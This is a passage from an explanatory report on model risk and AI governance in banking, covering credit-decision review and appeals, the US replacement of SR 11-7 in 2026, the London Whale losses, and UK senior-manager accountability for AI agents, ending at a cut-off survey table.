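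The difficulty is finding the unclear cases. Sargeant and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty by its entropy, which for a default probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and peaks at 1 when *p* is 50%. This measure makes sense if the cut-off between approval and refusal is 50%, as in their example. At a lender with a 20% cut-off, an applicant with a 50% chance of default has the highest possible entropy but is an obvious refusal. An applicant at 19% is borderline but has an entropy of only 0.70. Such a lender would do better to select cases close to its cut-off, or cases in which the model has little data on similar people.

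Selection can also be unfair. Groups with short or patchy credit histories tend to get more uncertain predictions, so more of their applications would go to a slower and less consistent process. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding the model's uncertain predictions from reviewers could amount to unlawful indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They prefer to show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones. But a nervous officer may treat the flag as a reason to refuse someone the model would have approved. Sargeant and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether flags lead to better decisions.

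### A right of appeal

An appeal lets the applicant select the case for review. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the person using the AI and too little on whether the person it judges can understand and question the decision. Applicants often have information that the model and the reviewer lack, such as that a recorded debt is a mistake or that a new job starts next month. The experiments suggest that this kind of information makes human review worthwhile.

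Suppose the model refuses 200 of the 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. If half of those 50 appeal, and so do a tenth of the other 150, reviewers get 40 cases, of which 25 are errors. At the same rates as before, they would correct 10 errors and wrongly approve about one applicant. That is a net gain of 9 correct decisions from 40 reviews, more per review than from the 200 unclear cases. New information from the applicants could raise the gain.

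This depends on wrongly refused applicants being much more likely to appeal than others, which is plausible but may not hold. Someone who doesn't know why the lender refused may not realise there is anything to dispute, and people with little time or confidence may never try. Appeals also cannot correct the model's mistaken approvals, because a borrower has no reason to complain until the repayments become unaffordable.

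## US model risk guidance from 2011 to 2026

Loan officers and appeals can correct some of a credit model's mistakes, but someone at the bank also has to decide whether the model is good enough to use. From 2011, the main US guidance on that decision was SR 11-7, in which regulators told banks to test their models and have independent staff challenge them. JPMorgan still lost about $6 billion in 2012 while relying on a faulty risk model. On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter, looser guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI.

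### How SR 11-7 worked

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve is the US central bank and supervises many banks, while the OCC supervises banks with a national charter. The guidance defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". This included methods for calculating credit scores, pricing complex securities and forecasting losses in a recession.

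Model risk is the harm that can come from relying on a model. The model may be wrong, or a bank may use a sound model for a purpose it does not suit. For example, a model built on data about salaried borrowers may misjudge self-employed borrowers.

Banks had to start with an inventory of the models they were using, developing or had recently retired. It was supposed to list each model's purpose, inputs, outputs and limits, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned checks. A bank can use such an inventory to see, for example, that four of its models rely on the same house-price forecast, so an error in that forecast would affect all four.

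Next came validation, generally by staff who had neither built the model nor used it. It had three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: validators examined the theory, the choice of variables and the data, including whether the data resembled the bank's own customers or markets. They also changed the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumped.
- Ongoing monitoring: the bank checked that data feeds and code still worked, compared the model with others, and studied the cases in which staff had overridden it.
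- Outcomes analysis: the bank compared the model's predictions with what happened. In back-testing, one form of this, it used a period that the developers had not used to build the model.

Suppose a credit model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default. About 100 should default, and if defaults are independent, the number will rarely fall below 80 or rise above 120 by chance. A count of 150 suggests a fault in the model, but a recession could also make many borrowers default together, so validators still have to find the cause.

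The regulators called their guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need the skill to find faults, a reason to look for them and enough standing in the bank to act on them. A junior analyst whose bonus depends on the trading desk may have the skill but lack the incentive and the standing.

Under SR 11-7, a bank's board of directors was ultimately responsible for model risk, and the board or its delegates reviewed the bank's policies every year. Each model had an owner in the business unit that used it, who was accountable for its use and performance. Risk staff could restrict a model's use, and internal auditors checked that the others had done their work. Supervisors therefore had a person to question about each model, though the guidance created no personal penalties.

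### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2012 it lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Bruno Iksil traded them in London, and other traders called him the London Whale because the positions were so large. A task force at the bank reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did so in March.

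The office measured its risk by value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one day in 20. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million while the office waited for a new VaR model that would show less risk.

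The developer of the new model had never built a VaR model and reported to a trader who had requested the new model. A separate Model Review Group had to approve it. The task force found that the group required only limited back-testing, and that it may have rushed and overlooked flaws because the office was pressing for a decision. The group approved the model on 30 January, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. Over the first quarter, the portfolio's face value rose from $51 billion to $157 billion.

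The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which always halved the measured change. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. The task force could not work out how much of the fall in VaR came from this mistake and how much from the new method. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

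More back-testing would probably have exposed the problem. If the true VaR was twice the reported figure and daily results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed the reported figure on about one day in five instead of one in 20. Over 60 trading days, that would happen about 12 times instead of 3. The bank could have run the model on past prices instead of waiting 60 days for new results.

SR 11-7 had been in force for almost ten months by then, and it covered most of what went wrong. In it, the regulators called spreadsheets "particularly prone to model risk" and told banks to test a revised model and the original side by side against real results. They also warned that model users seldom question a result that benefits them.

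The Senate subcommittee found, for example, that early in 2012 another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to what it did lose. A risk manager in the office dismissed the numbers as "garbage". Meanwhile, the office accepted a model that halved its VaR. The office also broke its risk limits more than 330 times in four months, and managers often raised the limit or ignored the breach.

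Osterrieder's lecture slides, *Model Risk Governance*, describe the case as traders modifying a VaR model to reduce reported risk. This is broadly fair, but the model also passed the bank's formal approval process. Nobody had hidden its workings, and a reviewer who opened the spreadsheet could have found the error with school arithmetic. The model was explainable, but reviewers failed to challenge it.

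Four regulators in the United States and the UK fined JPMorgan $920 million in 2013, about 15% of its losses. Ina Drew, who ran the office, left and gave back about two years' pay, and the board halved Dimon's pay for 2012. US prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues with hiding losses but dropped the case in 2017. That case concerned how traders had valued their positions, not how the bank had approved its model. The subcommittee also criticised the OCC, which had received notice of the limit breaches and the expected drop in VaR but did not investigate.

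### What changed in April 2026

The replacement appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, announces the same text. The two agencies issued it jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had adopted the old guidance in 2017. The OCC also withdrew several related documents, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

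| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies theory to produce estimates | Only "complex" methods, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model warrants |
| Use before validation | When validation is not feasible, with extra controls | Also for an urgent business need, with extra controls |
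| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible | No stated duties |
| Responsible staff | An owner for each model | Named people for key activities |
| Failure to follow it | Falls short of "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance keeps much of the old method, including effective challenge and all three parts of validation, but it no longer mentions the board of directors. The agencies ask for "well-defined accountability" without saying how senior the accountable people should be, whereas under the UK's equivalent, SS1/23, banks give a named senior manager overall responsibility.

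The agencies say that banks below the $30 billion threshold usually have controls that suit their size, but that the guidance may be relevant to one with unusually many or complex models. The threshold works less well when small banks share a supplier. If 50 banks with $10 billion in assets each buy the same credit model, $500 billion of assets depend on it, yet the guidance is not mainly meant for any of those banks.

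The new definition excludes some trivial cases, such as a spreadsheet that estimates next quarter's withdrawals by adding 5% to last quarter's, which could count as a model in 2011. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it applied statistical theory. But the new guidance also drops the 2011 warning about spreadsheets and the advice to control changes to a model's code. Neither definition would have helped much at Knight, where a program repeated orders, or at Citigroup, where someone entered a number in the wrong field, because neither error was a faulty estimate.

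Supervisory criticism means the findings that examiners send to a bank and expect it to fix. The promise not to criticise banks for ignoring the guidance partly restates existing rules. Since 2021, regulations have barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, and the 2026 text cites those regulations in a footnote. The footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" resulting from poor model risk management.

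The practical difference is that an examiner has to argue that skipping a step in the guidance was unsafe, not just show that the bank skipped it. At JPMorgan, anyone could have seen in January 2012 that the back-testing was thin, but the danger became obvious only in the spring, when the losses grew. An examiner who waits for clear evidence of danger may be too late to prevent the loss.

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to other kinds of AI, such as machine-learning models that score borrowers. If a bank replaces its scorecard with a language model that reads each application and estimates the chance of default, the guidance no longer covers the system, even though the decision is the same.

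### What applies to the excluded systems

In April 2026 the OCC said that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". In May the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as a plan, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. New guidance would take longer, since the agencies would only be gathering information at this stage.

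Until then, the agencies expect each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management and governance. Existing law still applies, including the duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the lack of guidance does not free banks from dealing with the risks. Most banks buy their language models from outside, so rules on suppliers matter too. Regulators proposed new guidance on third-party risk this year and extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

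Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use.

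The OCC (2026) issued the most detailed federal document, a framework for its own examiners, on 4 November. The framework uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, but mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework ranks systems by what could go wrong, how much authority they have and how closely people oversee them, rather than by how advanced they are. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This avoids the April guidance's odd exclusion of systems based on their technology.

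Under the framework described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may record an agent's purpose, which data and systems it can reach, what it can do, and when a person must review or suspend it. The board may name accountable executives and an owner for each use. These measures are close to the duties in SR 11-7, but the framework uses "may" where SR 11-7 used "should".

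According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which contains no enforceable standards. If a bank has named no owner for an AI agent, the examiner therefore can't cite the framework as a rule the bank broke. Prudent banks will probably still read the framework because their examiners have read it.

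### Why language models are hard to validate

A validator can check each number in a traditional scorecard against the data and calculate any applicant's score by hand. The scorecard might start at 600 points, subtract 40 for each missed payment and add 2 for each year in the same job. A language model passes the words of an application through billions of learned numbers, and no single one of them stands for missed payments. Even a validator who could see them all would struggle to explain why the model refused someone.

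Sensitivity analysis is also harder for language models. A validator can raise an applicant's income by 1% and see how the score changes, but there are countless ways to reword a letter without changing its meaning, and a language model may react to some of them. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same application can produce different answers. A validator can ask the model for its reasons, but the explanation is another output that someone has to check.

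Suppliers also may not tell a bank what data they used to train a model, and they may change the model after the bank has tested it. If a supplier updates its model every month and validation takes six weeks, the bank never runs a version it has finished validating.

Regulators have long accepted that banks can't always see inside a model. In 2011 they told banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models when a supplier kept its code secret. In 2026 they went further, saying that such comparisons, or measures of a model's interpretability, may be "more practical" for some models than evaluating the theory. A bank can therefore justify an opaque model partly by its performance.

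Validators can also compare a model with a simpler one to decide which cases to examine. Suppose a bank runs an opaque model and a scorecard on 10,000 past loans, and they disagree on 600. The opaque model is right on 350 of these and the scorecard on 250, so the opaque model gets 100 more loans right, a gain of one percentage point. Validators can then study the 600 loans. If most of the gain comes from one region during a property boom, it may not last, and the bank might prefer the scorecard, which it can explain.

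Testing a model's results can catch faults that a review of its theory misses, as it could have at JPMorgan. It can also show how often a system fails on cases like those in the test. If an AI system handles 1,000 such cases with no serious error, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.3%. At a million cases a year, that could still mean almost 3,000 serious errors. To lower that limit to 30 a year, the bank would need about 100,000 test cases without a serious error.

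Good test results are weaker evidence of how a model will perform in conditions the test did not include, such as a recession or a customer who tries to trick the system. Knowing how the model works helps in these cases. For example, a validator who sees that a scorecard does not account for unemployment can predict trouble before a recession begins. A refused applicant also cannot learn the reason for the refusal from a model's record, however accurate the model is.

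Agents also strain validation. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, argues that the guidance is built for models that produce estimates, while agents produce actions. A bank then needs to know whether an action is "authorized, reversible and bounded", as well as whether a number is accurate. The distinction is real, although a vendor has an interest in saying that banks need something new. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task correctly about 82% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

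Fixed limits like those on trading algorithms can contain the damage an agent causes even if nobody understands the agent. They work well for payments because their size is easy to measure, but the harm from bad advice to customers is much harder to cap.

### Relief or weaker accountability

The OCC presents the new guidance as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and base examinations more on risk. There is a good case for this. A bank with 600 models that spends two weeks a year reviewing each would use 1,200 working weeks. If it instead spent six weeks on each of the 100 most important models and a day on each of the others, the total would fall to about 700 weeks, and the most important models would get three times as much review time.

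SR 11-7 already allowed much of this, however. It called for effort to match risk, and a yearly review could simply confirm earlier work. The burden seems to have come partly from how banks and examiners read it. In 2025 the OCC clarified that the guidance did not require small community banks to validate every model each year. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule despite being labeled guidance.

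The same piece supports removing a framework that did not fit language models and was slowing their careful use, but warns that it is dangerous to put nothing in its place. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is less worried and thinks examiners can use tools they already have. Others want stricter rules. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop separate recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

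In the London Whale case, JPMorgan approved a bad model while the stricter 2011 guidance was in force, so restoring that text would not guarantee better challenge. But the reviewers gave way under pressure from the business, and reviewers can better resist such pressure if they can say that a supervisor will object. The 2026 guidance removes some of that support, though it may help banks focus on models like JPMorgan's, because it treats models that manage financial risk as generally more important. However, each bank decides which of its models matter most, and a unit that wants quick approval has a reason to understate the importance of its own.

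The agencies had good reason to leave out detailed validation methods for generative AI and agents, because such methods could soon be out of date. That reason applies much less to the inventory, the named owner and effective challenge. A bank can list its agents, put someone in charge of each and let an independent team switch one off, however the technology changes. These three parts of SR 11-7 provided most of its accountability, and keeping them would have reduced performance only slightly.

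Neither version does much to address market-wide risk. Under both, banks are expected to consider how their own models might fail together, but not how many other banks use the same models. A supervisor could find this overlap by comparing banks' inventories if banks listed their language models and the suppliers behind them. The April guidance gives banks no reason to list these, and a full inventory is optional under the OCC's framework.

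## The United Kingdom: named senior managers and AI agents

UK banks must name in advance the senior manager responsible for each part of their business, including technology. If the bank breaks a rule in that area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, regulators can fine the manager or ban them from the industry. A bank can therefore let an AI agent act without human approval and still have a person who is accountable for what it does. But regulators have punished few senior managers, and no bank's manager controls the handful of AI and cloud suppliers that most banks share.

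### Who has to answer

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. It followed a parliamentary inquiry into banking, which found that top bankers had escaped blame by saying they did not know about a problem or that a committee had made the decision. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce it.

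A person needs a regulator's approval before taking a designated senior role at a bank, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or head of operations and technology. Each of these managers has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what they answer for. The bank also keeps a map of how the statements fit together, so that someone is responsible for every part of the business.

Certification covers less senior staff who could do serious harm, including people who approve trading algorithms. The firm itself checks every year that these staff are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone at the firm.

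Under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a regulator can penalise a senior manager if it shows four things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The person was a senior manager there at the time.
3. The person was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take reasonable steps, for someone in that position, to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

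The regulator has to prove that a manager did not take reasonable steps. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had, but dropped the plan before it took effect. Fines have no upper limit, and the firm may not pay them on the manager's behalf. Regulators can also criticise a manager publicly, suspend them, restrict what they do or ban them. Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail commit a separate criminal offence and face up to seven years in prison.

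The FCA's view is that AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even when the firm has outsourced the system, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026).

### An agent that pays the wrong people

Suppose a bank's AI agent reads invoices for business customers and pays them. It makes 60 payments an hour, averaging £10,000 each. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the supplier updates the agent's underlying language model, and the agent starts misreading 5% of the invoices. About £30,000 an hour now goes to the wrong accounts. Nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later, when the total has reached £1.86 million.

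The customers would seek their money from the bank, and regulators could fine the bank if its controls had broken their rules. The regulators would then read the managers' statements of responsibilities. The head of business payments runs the service, the head of operations is responsible for technology and outsourcing, and another manager is responsible for model risk. All three may be responsible for part of the failure. If their statements left any part of it uncovered, the regulators would probably question the chief executive.

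The loss alone does not prove that anyone broke a rule. A bank with good controls can still lose money, and in that case no manager is liable. If the controls were poor, each manager's liability depends on what they did beforehand, which regulators are supposed to judge by what the manager could have known at the time.

The FCA has long said that it will not write special rules for AI, so managers have to work out reasonable steps from general guidance and past cases. For this agent they would probably include:

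- a daily limit on payments to accounts the bank has never paid before
- a contract that lets the bank keep the old version of the model until it has tested the new one
- an alert that reaches someone at the weekend who has the authority to stop the agent
- a record of who set the agent's limits, and why.

If all the wrong accounts were new, a limit of £50,000 a day would have capped the bank's loss at £200,000 over the four calendar days. A manager who had insisted on these controls would have a good defence, even though some of the money still went missing.

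Whether reasonable steps include human approval depends on the volume of payments. If a check takes 30 seconds, one person can review 60 payments in half an hour, so a regulator could fairly ask why nobody checked them, at least for new accounts. At 6,000 payments an hour, the bank would need 50 reviewers on duty day and night, and limits and tests would be more reasonable.

A manager does not have to understand the language model. They can delegate to specialists, but they have to choose competent ones and check their work. A head of operations who had never asked what happens when the supplier changes the model would struggle to show that they had overseen the work properly.

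### How often regulators punish managers

Regulators published penalties against only a handful of senior managers in the regime's first nine years. Most of the well-known cases concerned the manager's own honesty or openness. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and later received a ban and a second fine for misleading the FCA about his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein. Kristo Käärmann, who runs the payments company Wise, paid £350,000 in 2024 for not telling the FCA about a tax penalty.

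The case closest to an AI failure involves Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB. In April 2018 the bank moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform. The data transferred safely, but the platform did not work properly, so many customers could not use online, telephone or branch banking. TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in December 2022 the two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

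SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform and ran it with dozens of subcontractors. The PRA found that Abarca had not ensured that TSB kept assessing whether SABIS could do the work, and had accepted too little evidence that SABIS was ready. It fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023, after a 30% discount for settling. It relied on one of the conduct rules, which also requires managers to take reasonable steps.

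Abarca's case shows that a senior manager can be personally at fault for trusting a supplier's assurances, which is directly relevant to AI. The case is less impressive as a deterrent, because the fine came five years after the failure and was less than 0.2% of the bank's. No other TSB executive was fined, and neither was any senior manager at Citigroup after the mistaken order of 2022, although the PRA had criticised the firm's trading controls for years.

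Supporters of the regime argue that it works mainly before anything goes wrong, because a manager who has signed a statement of responsibilities asks more questions. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, a large majority of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but this is weak evidence because the firms were reporting on themselves to their supervisor. Still, unlike Knight Capital's certificate, the statements establish who is responsible for an activity before it fails, so managers cannot easily blame one another afterwards. In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping the principle of personal responsibility.

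### The UK's model risk principles

One of the responsibilities a bank must assign is model risk. The PRA's principles for managing it, known as SS1/23, date from May 2023 and took effect a year later. They apply to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. There are five:

1. Identify all models and rank them by risk.
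2. Govern them, with a board that approves the framework and a senior manager who has overall responsibility for it.
3. Develop and use them soundly, with suitable data and proper testing.
4. Have independent staff validate them.
5. Limit the damage when a model performs badly, for example by adjusting its results or restricting its use.

The UK principles resemble the old US guidance, SR 11-7, in many ways. But the UK definition of a model includes methods whose output is a judgement in words, so it can cover a language model that writes an assessment of a borrower. US regulators excluded such systems from their guidance in April 2026. The UK principles are also tied to personal accountability. They are expectations, so a bank does not break the law merely by departing from them, but a senior manager who ignored them would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

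In October 2025 the PRA discussed AI with chief risk officers from some of its largest firms, and in November it published its slides with observations on how firms were applying SS1/23. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) lists the topics: how much risk a bank is willing to take, how it ranks models, explainability, data and overfitting, independent validation, and monitoring. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training data, so it might classify 95% of past loans correctly but only 80% of new ones. The PRA treated all these topics as questions about applying the existing principles, and Breeden and Woods (2026) told ministers that the PRA would build on those principles during 2026.

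Generative AI has proved awkward to rank by risk. The Bank of England and the FCA run an AI Consortium, a group of experts from banks, technology companies and universities. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members said that firms often class generative systems as high-risk under SS1/23, regardless of what the systems are used for. A tool that summarises meetings may go through the same checks as one that sets credit limits. Members suggested that firms consider the safeguards around a model when ranking it. One member questioned whether complexity alone should determine the ranking, because banks have long experience with complex models and the new difficulty is unpredictable output.

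The consortium also wants banks to validate whole systems. An agent may combine a language model, written instructions, a search tool and payment software, and different people can change each one separately. Three versions of each make 81 possible combinations, so a bank may have approved every part but never tested the combination it is using.

### What firms would use instead of human approval

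In late 2025 the Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers about what was holding back their use of AI. According to the Bank's summary, participants supported the PRA's approach, and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. But several said they could not keep validating models in their usual way as generative and agentic systems spread. They said that tracing how inputs lead to outputs was no longer workable for the most complex models. They also doubted that a person could stay in the loop with agents, and wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system may do.

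Members made the same point in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In February, they expected human approval to come under strain as firms move agents from the back office into markets. One member thought errors might become hard to detect as firms use more AI, so firms would have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time instead of its output. By June, members were saying that firms relied widely on a human in the loop but that this might not be practical everywhere.

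One of their alternatives is an execution boundary, which separates the language model from the software that acts. In the invoice example, the model would only propose a payment. Ordinary software would then check the payee, the amount and the daily limit, and refuse any payment that failed. The model has no part in applying these checks, so they hold however persuasive or confused its reasoning is. But like the hard limits that blocked part of Citigroup's order, they would miss some errors, such as a wrong payment of an ordinary size to a familiar account.

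Another is wargaming, in which staff act out a failure before it happens. The consortium's group on novel uses of AI proposed four steps: identify the type of failure, find a signal that reveals it, decide the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen beforehand. For the invoice agent, the signal might be that payments to new accounts jump from 2% to 7% of the total. The evidence would be a few of the invoices and the version of the model that read them, and the control would be a block on new accounts. Staff who had rehearsed this might deal with the failure in ten minutes instead of a weekend.

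At the February meeting, some members pointed out that using a kill switch to shut off a faulty system could also impede payments across the financial system. Blocking only the new accounts would also address this concern, because a business could keep paying its regular suppliers.

The firms have an interest in this argument because they would save money if regulators stopped expecting human review. The summaries record opinions without saying who held them or how many people agreed. But the arithmetic of review supports the firms, and so do the lending experiments in which reviewers made a good model's decisions worse. Testing and limits still cannot provide a person who looked at the individual decision. If a customer asks why the agent paid a particular stranger, the bank may have only its logs and a manager who can explain how the agent was set up.

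### Breeden's case for new frameworks

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers in Portugal on 30 June 2026 that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. In the speech, *Agents of change*, she said that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic", and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed" (Breeden, 2026).

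Breeden did not say what those frameworks would contain. The senior managers regime already fits agents better than a rule requiring human approval would, because it holds a manager responsible for how an activity is run without making them approve each action. Its main gaps arise when several firms are involved. If a customer's own AI agent buys the wrong holiday, the fault could lie with the customer, the company that made the agent, the shop or the bank that sent the money. Breeden listed consent, disputes and liability for such purchases among the unresolved issues, and the Treasury plans to consult on how payments law should treat them.

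Breeden said that in trading, firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could make a bad day in the markets worse. Regulators therefore have to consider both whether each firm uses its models well and whether the system can observe and contain what the models do together. Breeden wanted central banks to study whether agents could take public policy goals into account, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is using a simulated market to test what makes agents herd, as part of a joint project called Logos.

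Some markets can already halt all trading. A halt only for AI agents would be new, and its effect would depend on the agents' share of the buy and sell orders. Suppose a falling market has 1,000 orders to sell and 500 to buy. If agents placed 700 of the sell orders and 300 of the buy orders, stopping them would leave 300 sell orders and 200 buy orders, a better balance. If they placed 500 of the sell orders and 400 of the buy orders, stopping them would leave 500 sell orders and 100 buy orders, and prices would probably fall faster. Whoever controlled the halt would need to know within seconds which case applied. Exchanges would also need a reliable way to tell an agent's orders from those of an older algorithm.

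Some consortium members doubt that AI creates dangers in markets beyond those of algorithmic trading in general. Others replied in the February meeting that AI operates on a larger scale and, unlike traditional algorithms, does not always respond to the same input in the same way. If the doubters are right, a general circuit breaker may be enough.

### The argument over "wait and see"

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee recommended that the Bank and the FCA run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks. It also said that by the end of 2026 the FCA should publish practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on how much assurance it expects from senior managers, and the Treasury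 should bring the major AI and cloud suppliers under supervision.

Breeden rejected the description in the letter of 1 April, and cited SS1/23, the consortium, a regular survey of firms, the market simulations and the meetings with chief risk officers. The regulators had also published the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), a paper on how their existing rules apply to AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five UK bodies that had produced material on AI in finance within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools.

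The regulators had clearly been active, but apart from SS1/23, nearly everything on Breeden's list was research, monitoring or discussion, none of which obliges firms to do anything. The regulators were also under pressure to promote AI adoption. On the day Breeden answered the committee, she and Woods also answered three ministers who had asked the regulators for a plan to help firms adopt AI.

The Bank has since made partial progress on stress tests. It will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), and is preparing an exercise in how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents. These exercises test whether firms can withstand attacks and disruption. But the committee had asked about market shocks, for which the Bank still relies on scenario analysis and simulation.

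The FCA's main response was the Mills Review, which examines the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executives, for the review in January and published it in July. The review describes a range of human roles. At one end is the operator, who uses AI as a tool. Next come the collaborator and the consultant, and at the other end are roles in which people only set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee results. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that the review expects people to move along this range by 2030, from being in the loop to being in command.

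Mills made seven recommendations but left the senior managers regime as it was, though A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. The review calls the existing rules a "credible foundation", the law firm HSF Kramer reports, but concludes that the FCA has to watch the whole system as well as individual firms. Mills also found that responsibility is becoming harder to divide between firms, senior managers, technology suppliers and model developers, according to Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review*. The financial industry group TheCityUK had raised this problem in its response to the review, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. It asked how the regime applies when a supplier is unregulated, although some of its members were wary of more guidance.

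The second stage came on 19 October, when the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports that the examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence. The FCA met the committee's deadline, but whether it answered the question about senior managers is less clear. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

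A manager who has a precise list of reasonable steps can follow it and stop thinking, and the list will soon be out of date. Without a list, a cautious manager may refuse useful systems, and a careless one can argue afterwards that nobody knew what the regulator wanted. Examples of reasonable steps are a sensible compromise if they are specific enough for a manager to work out, for instance, whether an agent that can make payments needs someone on duty at weekends. On 24 November the FCA added a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

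### How much autonomy agents have now

The Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, gives the headline figure, which compares with 75% in the 2024 survey, according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). Most firms that use agents keep them on a short lead, as the figures in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) indicate:

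| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
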